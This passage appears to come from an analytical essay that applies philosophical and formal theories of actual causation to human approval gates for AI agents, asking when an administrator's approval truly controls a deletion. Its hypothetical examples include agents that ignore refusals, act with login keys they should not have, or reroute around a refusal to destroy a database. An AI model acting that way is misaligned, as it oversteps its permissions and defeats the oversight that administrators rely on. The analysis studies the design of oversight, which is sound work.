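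Part of this dispute can be settled for software. Lewis admitted that nobody knows whether the major's order blocks the sergeant's somewhere in a soldier's brain, but an engineer can read a harness's source code to see which answer it checks first and whether it ever uses the other. More importantly for control, all sides agree that the major's order is a cause, and the administrator in the gate version could have stopped the deletion by refusing, even if approving had the same effect as staying silent.

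### When "anyway" means "probably"

So far we have assumed that the backup is certain to work. That may be reasonable for a timer, but an agent built on a language model can respond differently to the same refusal on different occasions. It might give up, ask again or use its login key. For such an agent, "it would have acted anyway" means that there was some probability that it would have.

An obvious measure is the effect of refusal, which is the probability of the action if the administrator approves minus its probability if the administrator refuses. If an approved deletion always runs and the agent would ignore a refusal 30% of the time, the effect of refusal is 0.7. Under Lewis's similar theory for chancy events, one event is a cause of another if the second would have been much less likely without the first.

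But a change in probability is not the same as actual causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone who switches off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, which happens to work. At a gate, the approval might cancel a clean-up script that completes a deletion 99% of the time and hand the job to an agent that succeeds 60% of the time. If the agent succeeds, the approval has caused the deletion even though it made the deletion less likely, with an effect of refusal of −0.39.

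An event can also make an effect more likely without causing it. Collins and colleagues describe a neuron that almost always fires when it receives a signal and has a 1% chance of firing without one. If the signal dies on the way and the neuron fires anyway, the signal's source made the firing far more likely but didn't cause it. Likewise, an approval might get lost in the network just before an agent stops waiting and acts without it. Collins and colleagues suggest measuring the probability just before the effect, when the signal has already died, but leave open whether this leads to a full theory.

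Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, takes a different approach and uses no probabilities. In an ordinary model, each equation gives one value. In a nondeterministic model, an equation may give a set of possible values. For an agent that might ignore a refusal, the backup equation becomes:

T ∈ {0, 1} if B = 1 and G = 0; otherwise T = 0

To find out what would have followed from a refusal, we record the actual result of each equation and then set H to 0. Each equation keeps its recorded result unless its inputs change, in which case it may give any value it allows. Here G becomes 0, so T may be 0 or 1, and the action might not have happened. For Beckers, that possibility is enough for counterfactual dependence, so the approval counts as a cause without our having to hold the backup fixed.

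If the backup is certain to work, Beckers needs another step, called a structural simplification. This removes a connection from the model and replaces the lost information with uncertainty. A connection may go only if its removal leaves one variable with no remaining path to another. Removing the connection from T to E gives:

E = 1 if G = 1; otherwise E ∈ {0, 1}

In this simpler model, the action might not have happened after a refusal. Under the 2025 definition, an event is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it in at least one permitted simplification, so the approval is an actual cause. The backup's readiness isn't one, because the action doesn't depend on it in the original model and every other permitted simplification removes its path to the action.

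Beckers also argues that the simplified model matters because people are rarely sure their causal model is right, and statements about actual causes help them test and communicate it. An engineer who believes that the timer would have worked may be wrong, and the simplified model allows for that possibility. This reason weakens as evidence for the timer's reliability grows. If the company has tested its timer a thousand times, it has little reason to take seriously a model in which the timer might fail.

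The definition also doesn't account for how likely the agent was to act anyway. An approval counts as a cause whether the agent would have ignored a refusal one time in a thousand or 999 times in a thousand. Beckers leaves a probabilistic version to future work. For now, the definition can identify the cause, but we still need the effect of refusal to know how much a refusal would have achieved.

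### Causing what one could not have prevented

A company could have a timer that approves every request after ten minutes, even if the administrator has refused it. Under the 2015 definition, an administrator who approves a hundred database deletions, each within the ten minutes, is an actual cause of all of them. If the administrator had refused every request, the company would still have lost the same hundred databases.

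This is why some people find causation too weak a test of control. If control includes the power to decide whether something happens, this administrator did not have control over the deletion. The test is also very easy to pass, because if the company invited a passer-by to click "approve" before the timer ran out, the passer-by would become a cause of the deletion.

Judgements about prevention support the objection. In an example that Lewis and others discuss, a fielder catches a ball that would otherwise have hit a thick wall in front of a window. Lewis reports being ambivalent about whether the catch kept the window safe: the ball never reached the wall, so the catch must have done it, but the window was safe whatever the fielder did. If the model includes a variable for whether the ball hits the wall, its equations match those for the approval and its backup. Collins and colleagues ask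 how someone can get credit for protecting a window that was never in danger. People seem to care about whether the outcome could ever have been different, as well as which process produced it.

Someone who wants to define control by causation has several replies, one of which is that the administrator still did it. Lewis held that being a preempting cause is enough to make an action a person's own and to make them responsible for it, even if a backup made the result inevitable. That may be right about responsibility, but the administrator with the timer could be fully responsible for a hundred approvals without having been able to save any of the databases.

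Another reply is to describe the effect more narrowly. Halpern and Pearl discuss heavy April rain that delays a forest fire from May to June. The rain caused the fire to happen in June, but it did not cause there to be a fire. Similarly, the administrator might have controlled the deletion at noon without controlling whether the database survived the night. This is accurate, but a company that installs an approval gate to protect customer data presumably cares more about whether the data survives.

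The most promising reply separates control over the agent from control over the outcome. With the nightly job as the backup, the agent would have done nothing after a refusal, so the administrator fully controlled the agent but not the other program. The same holds for a timer or a second reviewer if we count them as separate from the agent. However, the agent would then delete the database on their approval, so the administrator controls only whether the agent acts on the administrator's own authority.

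The reply fails when the backup is the agent's own readiness to act without permission, because a refusal would then have changed only whether the agent had permission. If the agent would ignore one refusal in a hundred, the administrator keeps nearly all the control the gate was meant to provide. If it would ignore every refusal, the approval still causes the deletion under the 2015 definition, but the administrator cannot stop the agent.

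## If two authorisations were each enough, did either cause the action?

A timer or a nightly job deletes the database only if the administrator's approval has not already led to its deletion. In the double authorisation case, the administrator and the automatic rule both approve, either approval is enough on its own, and neither stops the other from taking effect.

### What each approval did

Let H stand for the administrator's approval, as before, and let B now stand for the rule's approval. The deletion follows this equation:

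E = H ∨ B

| Setting | H | B | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| do(H=0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(B=0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(H=0, B=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing either approval alone leaves E at 1, so neither approval passes the but-for test. The agent's request does pass it, because without a request there would be nothing to approve. If the but-for test alone determined causation, then once the gate had a second source of approval, the agent's request would still be a cause of the deletion, but neither approval would be.

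This assumes that the rule's approval still stands if the administrator refuses. A refusal would override that approval at a gate where the human answer takes priority over the automatic one.

The equation has the same form as the one for the fire that either the match or the lightning is enough to start, so the same verdicts apply. Under the 2005 definition, each approval is a cause. Under the 2015 definition, the pair is one joint cause and each approval is part of it. Neither verdict changes if the harness counts the approvals and then checks that there is at least one. Halpern points out that under some rival definitions, neither approval is a cause once this counting step is added.

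*What caused what?* (2017) objects that the 2015 definition arguably reverses the logic of the two cases, because it finds two separate causes when the outcome needs both events and one combined cause when either is enough. The paper's own account does the opposite. When either event is enough, the cause is one or the other, and it is indeterminate which. That account fits the question of what was enough for the deletion, but the 2015 verdict fits the question of what would have prevented it, which matters more for control. If the gate needs both approvals, one refusal is enough to save the database; if it needs only one approval, it takes two refusals.

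### Cause or part of a cause?

If the administrator claims to have controlled the deletion, it matters whether their approval was a cause or only part of one. Under the 2015 definition, an approval that passes the but-for test is a cause by itself. An approval that is only part of a cause must therefore have failed the test, which means the administrator could not have saved the database by refusing. If the approval was a full cause, refusing may still not have saved the database, because an approval with a reliable backup is a cause even though a refusal would have changed nothing.

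The administrator might reply that they and the rule controlled the deletion together. That claim would be meaningful if someone could have changed both approvals. An administrator who can also suspend the rule for this database could have changed both. If another department owns the rule, the administrator and that department would have had to coordinate before the request ran. If nobody could have changed the rule in time, the joint cause includes an approval that nobody could have withheld.

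An approval can be part of a cause without contributing anything to the outcome. In the case where the agent never used its approval because it crashed, and a clean-up job deleted the database instead, the approval is not part of any cause if the job was going to run regardless. But the result changes if the job runs only when the agent fails to resume. If there had been neither an approval nor a crash, the agent would have resumed without permission to delete anything, the job would not have run, and the database would have survived. Removing only the approval or only the crash would not have saved it, so the unused approval is part of a cause under the 2015 definition. Beckers uses a case with this structure, involving gunmen, as an objection to that definition.

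### The NESS test

Legal theorists have a different test for such cases, called NESS, under which an event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set. The event must belong to a set of events that all occurred and that together were enough for the outcome, but would not have been enough without it. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) traces the test to Hart and Honoré and credits the legal scholar Richard Wright with working it out in detail.

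Here is how it applies to the administrator:

- The agent requested the deletion and the administrator approved it.
- Together, these two events are enough for the deletion, whatever the rule does.
- The request alone is not enough.

The administrator's approval is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the rule's. Under the but-for test, an event is a cause only if it was necessary given everything else that happened. The NESS test leaves the rule's approval out of the set that contains the administrator's, so within that set the rule's approval cannot make up for a refusal by the administrator. Because the other approval is left out, passing the NESS test doesn't show that a refusal would have prevented the action. *AUDITA* (2026), a method for tracing harmful outcomes in systems of several AI agents, adopts the NESS test as its legal standard of causation.

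The difficulty with the NESS test is deciding what counts as "sufficient". Halpern discusses a case in which Claire poisons Pamela's tea and Pamela drinks it, but David shoots her dead before the poison takes effect. The poisoning and the drinking together seem to be enough for her death, and the drinking alone is not, so the poisoning looks like a cause. Wright answers that the poison counts only if Pamela was alive when it took effect. Halpern objects that the poisoning and the drinking guarantee her death either way. A strict list of sufficient conditions might also have to include that she was not immune and that nobody gave her an antidote, and it is unclear where the list would stop. Halpern therefore thinks a formal version of the test needs structural equations, which later definitions based on NESS use.

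### Half a dose and a full dose

Overdetermination is harder to tell from preemption when the contributions are unequal. In an example from Dyrkolbotn, one dose of a poison is deadly. Jane gives Bob half a dose, Julie gives him a full dose, and Bob dies. Jane and Julie could each have given any amount, including none.

Julie's dose passes the but-for test, because Jane's half dose alone would not have killed Bob. Jane's dose is not a cause under the NESS test, because it was not enough without Julie's, which was enough on its own. Under the 2015 definition, Jane's dose is not even part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions it is a cause, because the analyst may suppose that Julie gave only half a dose.

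Small changes to the story alter the 2015 verdict:

- If Julie could have given only half a dose or a full one, Jane's dose becomes part of a cause. Julie could no longer have saved Bob alone, because two half doses are deadly.
- If Mary and Mia replace Julie and each give 99% of a dose, Jane's dose is again part of a cause, although it is now a smaller share of the poison.

Dyrkolbotn argues that if Jane's dose was not a cause in the original story, something must have preempted it, but nothing in the model shows that Julie's poison stopped Jane's from working. The fact that Julie's dose was a cause is not enough to show this, because then any two overdetermining causes would each count as blocking the other. Dyrkolbotn would therefore count Jane's dose as a contribution to the death, and sees no reason for its status to depend on what Julie could have done instead.

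This is persuasive as an account of contribution. But Julie's options do affect who could have saved Bob, so the 2015 verdicts are less strange than they look as judgements about control. Suppose a gate allows a deletion once approvals total 100 points, and a trainee's approval is worth 50 and a manager's 100. If both approve, the trainee has added to the total, but only the manager could have stopped the deletion by withholding approval.

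### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict on causation treats one of two sufficient approvals the same as one of twenty. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* instead gives each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each winning voter's degree is 1.

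*Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) adapts the measure to the 2015 definition. The adapted measure is 1 divided by the sum of the number of events in the joint cause and the number of variables held fixed. The two formulas agree when each approval is sufficient on its own. The table compares them with the effect of a refusal, first when all the other approvals are certain and then when each of the others has an independent 10% chance of being missing.

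| Sufficient approvals | k | Degree of responsibility | Effect of refusal, others certain | Effect of refusal, others missing 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.001 |

A smaller degree of responsibility does not necessarily mean less control. An administrator who is one of two approvers has twice the responsibility of an administrator who is one of four, but neither can save the database by refusing if the other approvals are certain. If the other approvals are uncertain, adding more does reduce each administrator's control, but much faster than it reduces their degree of responsibility.

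Halpern calls the formula "admittedly a naive definition" and mentions 1/2^k as an alternative. The alternative happens to equal the effect of refusal when each of the other approvals is as likely to be missing as present. The original formula also doesn't distinguish overdetermination from preemption well. In the version that Alechina and colleagues use, an approval with a ready backup also has a degree of 1/2, because the cause is one event and the analyst holds one variable fixed.

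Chockler and Halpern suggest reading low degrees of responsibility as a sign of fault tolerance. If any one of three components can do a job, each has a degree of 1/3, and the system can survive the failure of two. The same tolerance is bad in an approval gate, because when any one of four approvals is enough, the deletion goes ahead despite any three refusals.

They also define a degree of blame, which averages the degree of responsibility over the situations the person thought possible. Suppose the administrator thought the rule was equally likely to approve or not. The administrator's degree of responsibility would be 1/2 if the rule approved and 1 if it did not, so their degree of blame is 3/4. Neither measure depends on intentions, so a careful approval and a careless one get the same score if the administrator's beliefs are the same.

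### When nobody alone could have prevented it

Each of two approvers can point to the other as an excuse. Beckers considers the proposal that people are responsible for an outcome only if they believed that acting differently would have made it less likely. Under that proposal, if two assassins are each certain that the other will shoot, neither is responsible for the death, which Beckers finds unacceptable. Beckers would also hold people responsible if they could have lowered their chance of causing the outcome without making the outcome more likely. Under this added condition, an administrator who approves a deletion because the rule will approve it anyway is responsible, even though a refusal would not have saved the database.

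This closes the responsibility gap but not the control gap. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) directly study the power to prevent an outcome. They count a participant as responsible only if, at some point, that participant could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. In one of their examples, launching nuclear missiles requires an order from the US President and then two officers turning their keys at the same time. If the missiles launch, all three are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If they don't, nobody is responsible, because no one could have guaranteed a launch alone.

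A gate that accepts either approval has the opposite gap in responsibility. If we treat the rule as a participant that answers at the same time as the administrator, neither can guarantee that the database survives, so nobody is responsible if it is deleted. If it survives, both are responsible, because either could have guaranteed its deletion. Requiring both approvals would leave nobody responsible for the database's survival instead of its deletion, which presumably does less harm.

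Naumov and Tao prove that a procedure with two possible outcomes has no such gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every possible course of events passes through a point where one participant can guarantee either outcome. This participant can differ from case to case and need not use the power. In their example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three that votes by majority. No committee member can guarantee the result, but the dean could have, so the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides. An administrator who can either answer a request or pass it to several automatic reviewers is in the same position as the dean.

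The theorem assumes that participants know what has happened so far. In Naumov and Tao's example, Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob picks one without knowing which is which. Bob could have picked the other straw, but he did not know how to get the result he wanted. An administrator who must block one of two unlabelled requests, only one of which deletes a live database, has the same problem. When Naumov and Tao require participants to know how to prevent an outcome, an elected dictatorship still guarantees that there are no gaps if the dictator has that knowledge, but other arrangements do too.

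## If refusal only sends the agent by another route, is approval a cause?

A nightly job or an automatic rule is in place before the administrator answers, but in the rerouting case the refusal itself opens the second route. If the administrator refuses, the agent moves the database to a temporary disk, where the next hourly wipe destroys it. The approval is therefore a switch, an event that determines which route leads to an outcome that happens either way.

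### The switch model

Let G again stand for the action running through the gate, and let T now stand for the detour. Suppose for simplicity that the agent always takes the detour after a refusal and that the detour always works:

G = H

T = ¬H

E = G ∨ T

| Setting | H | G | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What actually happened | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| do(H=0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| do(H=0, T=0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

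In the backup model, the equation for T was B ∧ ¬G, where B meant the backup was ready. The extra variable matters because someone could cancel the nightly job, and a refusal would then save the database. The switch model has no such variable, so one route runs and the database is lost whether the administrator approves or refuses.

The usual example is a railway case that Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch, which sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, and the train arrives exactly when and how it would have anyway. According to Beckers, the majority view is that the flip did not cause the arrival. But most people do say that the first assassin caused the dictator's death, even though the second would have fired if the first had not. A definition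 that agrees with both judgements must count the approval as a cause in the backup case but not in the rerouting case.

### Dependence and production

In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Hall argued that the word "cause" covers two relations. The first is dependence, which the but-for test checks. The second is production, in which one event brings about another through a chain of intermediate events. De Vreese and Weber (2008), in *Conceptual Analysis of Causation*, called Hall probably the most influential defender of this kind of pluralism.

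Hall divides five common beliefs about causation between the two relations. Two are true of dependence:

- If one event depends on another, the second is a cause of the first.
- An omission can be a cause.

The other three are true of production:

- A continuous series of events in space and time connects a cause to its effect.
- Whether a process is causal depends on the process itself and the laws of nature, and not on what else was waiting nearby.
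- If one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first causes the third.

On the view that omissions don't produce outcomes, approving an action at a gate differs from letting a veto period run out. In the second case the person has done nothing, so the action may depend on their silence, but their silence does not produce it.

In the backup case, the approval releases the command that deletes the database. The approval therefore produces the deletion, although the deletion does not depend on it. The same is true in the rerouting case, where a chain runs from the approval through the gate to the deletion, and the database would have been lost anyway. Yet people call the approval a cause only in the backup case. They seem to judge the backup case by production and the rerouting case by dependence.

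One response is to deny that whenever one event produces a second and the second produces a third, the first also produces the third. In a well-known example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking caused the survival, but few people would say the boulder caused the survival. Similarly, an agent's reckless request may prompt a refusal that saves a database, without the request being a cause of the database's survival.

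Lee and Bareinboim respond differently, arguing that a switch only selects which path will lead to the outcome. The switch itself produces nothing, and neither setting produces the outcome any more than the other. This fits the majority view, but "producing" still needs a formal definition if a chain of events is not enough.

### Why the 2015 definition counts a switch

Under the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, the approval is an actual cause, as the last row of the table shows. The agent did not take the detour, so we may hold T at its actual value of 0 while changing the approval to a refusal, and the database then survives.

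The definition counts the administrator's answer as a cause of the loss whether they approve or refuse. If the administrator had refused, the detour would have run and the gate route would not have. Holding G at 0 and changing the refusal to an approval would then save the database, so the refusal would also count as a cause.

Dyrkolbotn doubts that this is a mistake. If the train could not use the other track, flipping the switch would decide whether it arrived, so the switch does contribute to the arrival. This is a fair point about how the train got there, but it is weak evidence of control because it relies on a situation in which the agent accepts a refusal, and this agent never does.

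Halpern's reply again relies on ranking situations by how normal they are. A train that takes neither track is presumably abnormal, so the flip does not count as a cause. The reply works less well for an AI agent, because an agent that stops after a refusal is doing what its rules require, even if it has never stopped before. The approval therefore still counts as a cause if "normal" means permitted, but not if it means usual.

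### Would a refusal have produced the same result?

Beckers and Vennekens (2015) took another approach in *The Transitivity and Asymmetry of Actual Causation*, proposing that if an event caused an outcome, its absence would not also have caused that outcome. This asymmetry principle directly rules out switches as causes, since either setting leads to the same result.

Beckers and Vennekens build on this idea in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* (2018). Their definition treats dependence as sufficient for causation and production as necessary. Leaving timing aside, an event is a cause if it produces the outcome and its absence would not have produced the outcome. An event produces an outcome when a chain of NESS causes leads from one to the other.

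In the rerouting case, the definition works as follows:

- The approval is enough for the gate route to run, and the gate route is enough for the loss, so the approval produces the loss.
- After a refusal, the refusal is enough for the detour, and the detour is enough for the loss, so the refusal would have produced it too.

The approval is therefore not a cause. Unfortunately, the same reasoning applies to the backup. After a refusal, the gate route does not run. The backup's being ready is not enough to make it run, but being ready while the gate route does not run is enough. So the refusal would have produced the deletion, and the approval is not a cause here either.

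Beckers and Vennekens avoid this result for late preemption by adding times to the model. They object that holding the backup fixed ignores why it failed, which is that it arrived too late. In their model of the two rock-throwers, Billy's rock reaches the bottle's position whatever Suzy does, but it arrives after the bottle has broken and so cannot have broken it. Not throwing would not have set Billy's rock in motion, so Suzy's throw counts as a cause. This treatment fits the nightly job well, because the job runs long after the approved deletion, but it doesn't fit a timer that the approval cancels, because then nothing arrives late.

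Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, instead weakens the test by comparing paths. An event is a cause if it produces the outcome along some path and its absence would not have produced the outcome along that path or any part of it. With a backup, the approval works through G, whereas a refusal would have worked through T as well. The approval therefore counts as a cause, because it changed how the deletion came about.

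The change also makes a switch count as a cause again. In the rerouting case, the approval works through G and the refusal through T, so the approval counts as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim point out that the 2020 paper does not discuss this consequence. They also show that the nondeterministic definition Beckers published in 2025 has the same problem. Removing the connection from T to E makes the approval a cause here, just as it did in the backup case.

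### Removing information

In *Actual Causation*, Andreas and Günther (2022) start with a model that contains all the equations but too few of the facts to settle whether the outcome happened, rather than by imagining that the approval was missing. An event is a cause if adding it to such a model settles that the outcome happens, and no actual fact or set of facts can interfere with this. But the event is not a cause if adding its absence to such a model would also settle that the outcome happens.

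In the backup case, the model keeps all the equations and only one fact, that the backup did not run. This leaves the deletion open, because the model no longer includes the approval. If the approval is added, the gate route runs and deletes the database. Adding a refusal to a model that leaves the deletion open never guarantees the deletion. That would require the fact that the backup was ready, and a model with that fact already guarantees the deletion. The approval is therefore a cause.

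In the rerouting case, the three equations alone imply that the database is lost, because one route or the other must run. No model leaves the loss open, so the method cannot start, and under it nothing the administrator does can count as causing the loss.

The further condition is for more realistic switches, in which each route also needs something else. Suppose the gate route needs a working delete command and the detour needs write access to the temporary disk. A model that includes only the delete command leaves open whether the loss occurs, and adding the approval implies that it does. A model that includes only the write access also leaves this open, but adding the refusal implies the loss. Because either answer can bring about the loss, the approval is not a cause.

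These are the verdicts most people want, but Andreas and Günther have since changed how they distinguish switches from preemption. Beckers (2026) counts seven definitions in seven of their papers. Their earlier work distinguished the two cases by the structure of the equations alone. Some of their more recent definitions also depend on whether the backup's readiness is deviant, for instance because it breaks a moral norm.

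Beckers objects with a second backup case, in which a trainee surgeon saves a patient while a supervisor stands ready to operate if the trainee loses their nerve. This has the same structure as the case of a trainee assassin with a supervisor. But a supervising surgeon ought to be ready, so the more recent definitions imply that the trainee's operation did not cause the patient to survive.

An approval gate produces an equally odd contrast. The approval would not be a cause if the backup is a nightly job the company properly scheduled, but it would be one if the backup is an agent holding a login key it should not have. Refusal is useless in both cases, and if anything the administrator in the second case has less control, because their own agent will ignore them.

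### Productive actual causation

Lee and Bareinboim's definition combines dependence, production and asymmetry. In outline, X = x caused the outcome if there is some alternative value x′ that meets three conditions:

1. *Dependence.* Changing X to x′, while setting some other variables W to chosen values, would have prevented the outcome. No smaller part of this combined change could have prevented it.
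2. *Production.* A path leads from X to the outcome, and every variable between them changes when X and W are changed. Each of those variables is itself a cause of the outcome.
3. *Asymmetry.* If X had been x′, then x′ would not have met the first two conditions for the same outcome.

W may include only variables that changing X alone would not have changed. The result depends largely on this limit, which also ruled out the antidote in the case of the two glasses. Unlike in the 2015 Halpern–Pearl definition, the analyst may set the variables in W to values they did not actually have.

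In the rerouting case, a refusal changes both G and T, so neither can be in W. The only test left is to change approval to refusal, and the database is still lost when we do. The first condition fails, so the approval is not a cause.

In the backup case, the nightly job's readiness, B, does not depend on the administrator's answer. We may therefore suppose that nobody scheduled the job:

- With a refusal and no job, the database survives. Neither change would have saved it alone, so the dependence condition holds.
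- The path runs from the approval through G to the deletion. G changes from 1 to 0, and the same test shows that G is itself a cause.
- If the administrator had refused, the job would have deleted the database. Changing the refusal back to an approval would also have led to the deletion, with or without the job. The refusal therefore fails the dependence condition, as asymmetry requires.

The approval is a cause, but the job is not, because the job could affect the database only by running, and it doesn't run in either the actual case or the test situation.

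This definition needs only a case in which nobody scheduled the job, whereas the 2015 definition needs one in which a backup is ready but does nothing for no apparent reason. The method also works when approval removes an obstacle. In one of Lee and Bareinboim's examples, a fighter shoots down an interceptor that would have stopped a bomber, and the fighter counts as a cause of the bombing. At many gates, approval similarly lifts a hold on a command that is already waiting.

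| Definition | Is approval a cause with the nightly job as backup? | Is approval a cause in the rerouting case? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | No | No |
| Halpern–Pearl, 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers and Vennekens, 2018 | No, but yes if the model includes timing | No |
| Beckers, counterfactual NESS | Yes | Yes |
| Beckers, 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| Andreas and Günther, 2022 | Yes | No |
| Lee and Bareinboim, 2026 | Yes | No |

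Lee and Bareinboim present their definition as the first in the standard framework to classify all the usual cases correctly. They do not compare it with Andreas and Günther's 2022 definition, which classifies these two cases the same way.

### Backups that react to the approval

The two cases are harder to separate when the backup responds to what the administrator does. Suppose an approval cancels a timer and a refusal leaves it running. Lee and Bareinboim discuss a similar case, in which Billy decides not to throw because he sees Suzy throw. If his willingness to throw is modeled as background, Suzy's throw alone determines who breaks the bottle. The model then has the same equations as a switch, and her throw is not a cause. The choice of model therefore affects whether an action counts as a cause.

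They suggest two ways to recover the usual judgement. The first is to describe the outcome more precisely, as Suzy breaking the bottle. The second borrows the legal doctrine of *novus actus interveniens*, under which a voluntary act by someone else breaks the causal chain. The modeller marks Billy as an independent actor, cuts the link between Suzy's throw and his decision, and keeps his decision as it actually was. In this model, the bottle would have survived without her throw, so her throw is a cause.

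If we treat the AI agent as an independent actor, the approval in the rerouting case also becomes a cause. This may be reasonable when deciding whom to blame for a detour. It is the wrong way to assess control, because the gate was installed to govern what the agent does, including what it does after a refusal.

### Choosing how the database is lost

An administrator who can only choose the route does not control whether the database survives. It is lost whether they approve or refuse, so refusing has no effect on the outcome, and calling the approval a cause does not change that. Refusing also has no effect in the case of the nightly job, but there the last two definitions in the table count the approval as a cause. So even a definition that matches ordinary judgement in both cases distinguishes between two administrators who are equally unable to save the database.

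The two cases still differ, as Andreas and Günther point out in a note. If Suzy had not thrown, that would not have helped to break the bottle, but setting the switch the other way would have helped the train to arrive. Similarly, when a nightly job would delete the database anyway, refusing contributes nothing to the deletion, and the agent obeys. In the rerouting case, the refusal prompts the agent to delete the database another way. The first administrator therefore still controls the agent, while the second controls only which method it uses.

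Control over the method can be worth having. Hall's example stipulates that the train arrives at the same time and in the same manner on either track, but real alternatives are rarely so similar. Deletion through the gate might leave a log entry and a copy that the company can restore for a month. Using the temporary disk might leave neither, and might let other users read the customer data until the next wipe. An administrator who approves the deletion to avoid this has made a real difference. A model with a single variable for "the database is lost" omits that difference.

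We can include the route by giving the outcome three values: deleted through the gate, lost through the detour, or still there. The approval then passes the but-for test as a cause of deletion through the gate. Lee and Bareinboim make the same point with two people, Alice and Bob, who each send a file to a server that keeps only the first one to arrive. If Alice's arrives first, she alone caused the server to hold her file. But both are causes of the server holding any file at all, because either would have been enough.

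One objection is that this makes causation too easy, because if the outcome includes every detail, anyone who slows the network by a second becomes a cause of the deletion. Lee and Bareinboim answer that the question being asked sets the level of detail. To explain why the database was lost, we compare its loss with its survival, so the route is irrelevant. For a company, the relevant contrast depends on what the gate is for. The administrator in this example has some of the control the company wanted if the gate is meant to keep customer data from being exposed, but none if it is meant to prevent the loss of data.

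The administrator also has to know about both routes to choose between them. An administrator who has never heard of the temporary disk may think they are deciding whether to keep the database. If they do know about it, they have a reason to approve a deletion they would otherwise have refused, because deletion through the gate at least leaves a copy. Their approval is then evidence about which kind of loss they prefer, and the company would be wrong to read it as agreement that the database should be deleted. To let the administrator decide whether to keep the database, the company would have to put moves to the temporary disk behind the gate too, so that refusing both requests would save it.

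## Does the verdict depend on how the case is modelled?

The equations for the nightly job and the rerouting agent differ only in the variable B. If an analyst takes the job's readiness for granted and drops B, the job's equations become the same as those of an agent that works around refusals. The verdict on the administrator's approval then changes under some definitions, even though nothing at the company has changed.

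### Four models of one approval

At least four models correctly describe the approval with the nightly job as its backup.

The *coarse model* contains only the approval, the job and the outcome, with E = H ∨ B. This is the equation for two sufficient authorisations, so the verdicts are the same. The approval and the job are each a cause under the 2005 Halpern–Pearl definition, and together they form one joint cause under the 2015 definition.

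The *detailed model* adds a variable for each route to deletion, G for the approved action and T for the scheduled job. The approval is then a cause under the 2015 definition, because we may hold T at its actual value of 0, and with T at 0 a refusal would have saved the database. The 2005 definition also counts the approval as a cause, because the deletion would have depended on it if nobody had scheduled the job. Neither definition counts the job as a cause. The job being ready could matter only after a refusal, and the 2005 definition then requires that the database still be lost when T is set back to 0, but in that case the database would survive.

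The *fixed-backup model* moves the job into the context and keeps only H and E as variables. Since the job will run if needed, E is 1 whatever the administrator answers, and there is no other variable to hold fixed. The approval is therefore not a cause under either version, and the job cannot be one because it is part of the context.

The *timed model* keeps H and B but records how and when the database was lost. E is 0 if the database survives, 1 if the agent deletes it at noon through the gate, and 2 if the job deletes it at two. A refusal would have changed E from 1 to 2, so the approval passes the but-for test. The job is not a cause of E = 1 under either version.

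| Model | Outcome in question | Approval, 2005 | Approval, 2015 | Job, 2005 | Job, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Database deleted | Cause | Part of a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Detailed | Database deleted | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Fixed backup | Database deleted | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not in the model | Not in the model |
| Timed | Deleted at noon through the gate | Cause | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |

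The timed model's verdict in the approval's favour applies to a narrower event than the database being deleted at all (E = 1 or E = 2). For that broader event, the timed model gives the same verdicts as the coarse model.

None of these models contains a false equation. *Actual causation and the art of modeling*, by Halpern and Hitchcock, explains how this is possible. Once someone has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and an experiment could in principle check them. But the choice of variables is partly subjective. A traffic engineer may blame a car crash on the design of the road, while a sociologist blames the pub where the driver got drunk. They have chosen different variables, and both may be right.

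The verdict also depends on which values a variable can take. If the action runs on a timer that a refusal cancels, the approval passes the but-for test only if the possible values of H include "refuse" as well as "no answer". A variable can also exclude a possible cause by presupposing it. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a variable for whether Jones dies just before turning 80 has no value if Jones was never born, so a model that uses it cannot represent the birth as a cause of the death. Similarly, a variable for whether the administrator approves or refuses *this request* presupposes the request, so the model cannot represent the request as a cause.

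### Is the backup a variable or part of the background?

Lee and Bareinboim say that the difference between preemption and switching is a question of modelling and depends on intermediate variables such as G and T. But if we apply their 2026 definition to the approval, the result depends on B.

Suppose first that B is a variable. The approval is then a cause in the detailed model, as before, because the analyst may suppose that nobody scheduled the job. It is also a cause in the coarse model for the same reason, though the path from approval to deletion there is a single step. Adding G and T changes only the verdict on the job, which is a cause in the coarse model but not in the detailed one.

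Fixing B at 1 while keeping G and T makes the model behave like the one for the rerouting case, so the approval is not a cause, even though the model contains both intermediate variables.

| | G and T included | G and T left out |
|---|---|---|
| B is a variable | 2026: cause. 2015: cause | 2026: cause. 2015: part of a cause |
| B is fixed at 1 | 2026: not a cause. 2015: cause | 2026: not a cause. 2015: not a cause |

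The 2015 definition is the one that is sensitive to G and T. In their own example of a model without intermediates, Lee and Bareinboim set the backup to 1 before reaching a verdict, which makes the missing intermediates look responsible for that verdict.

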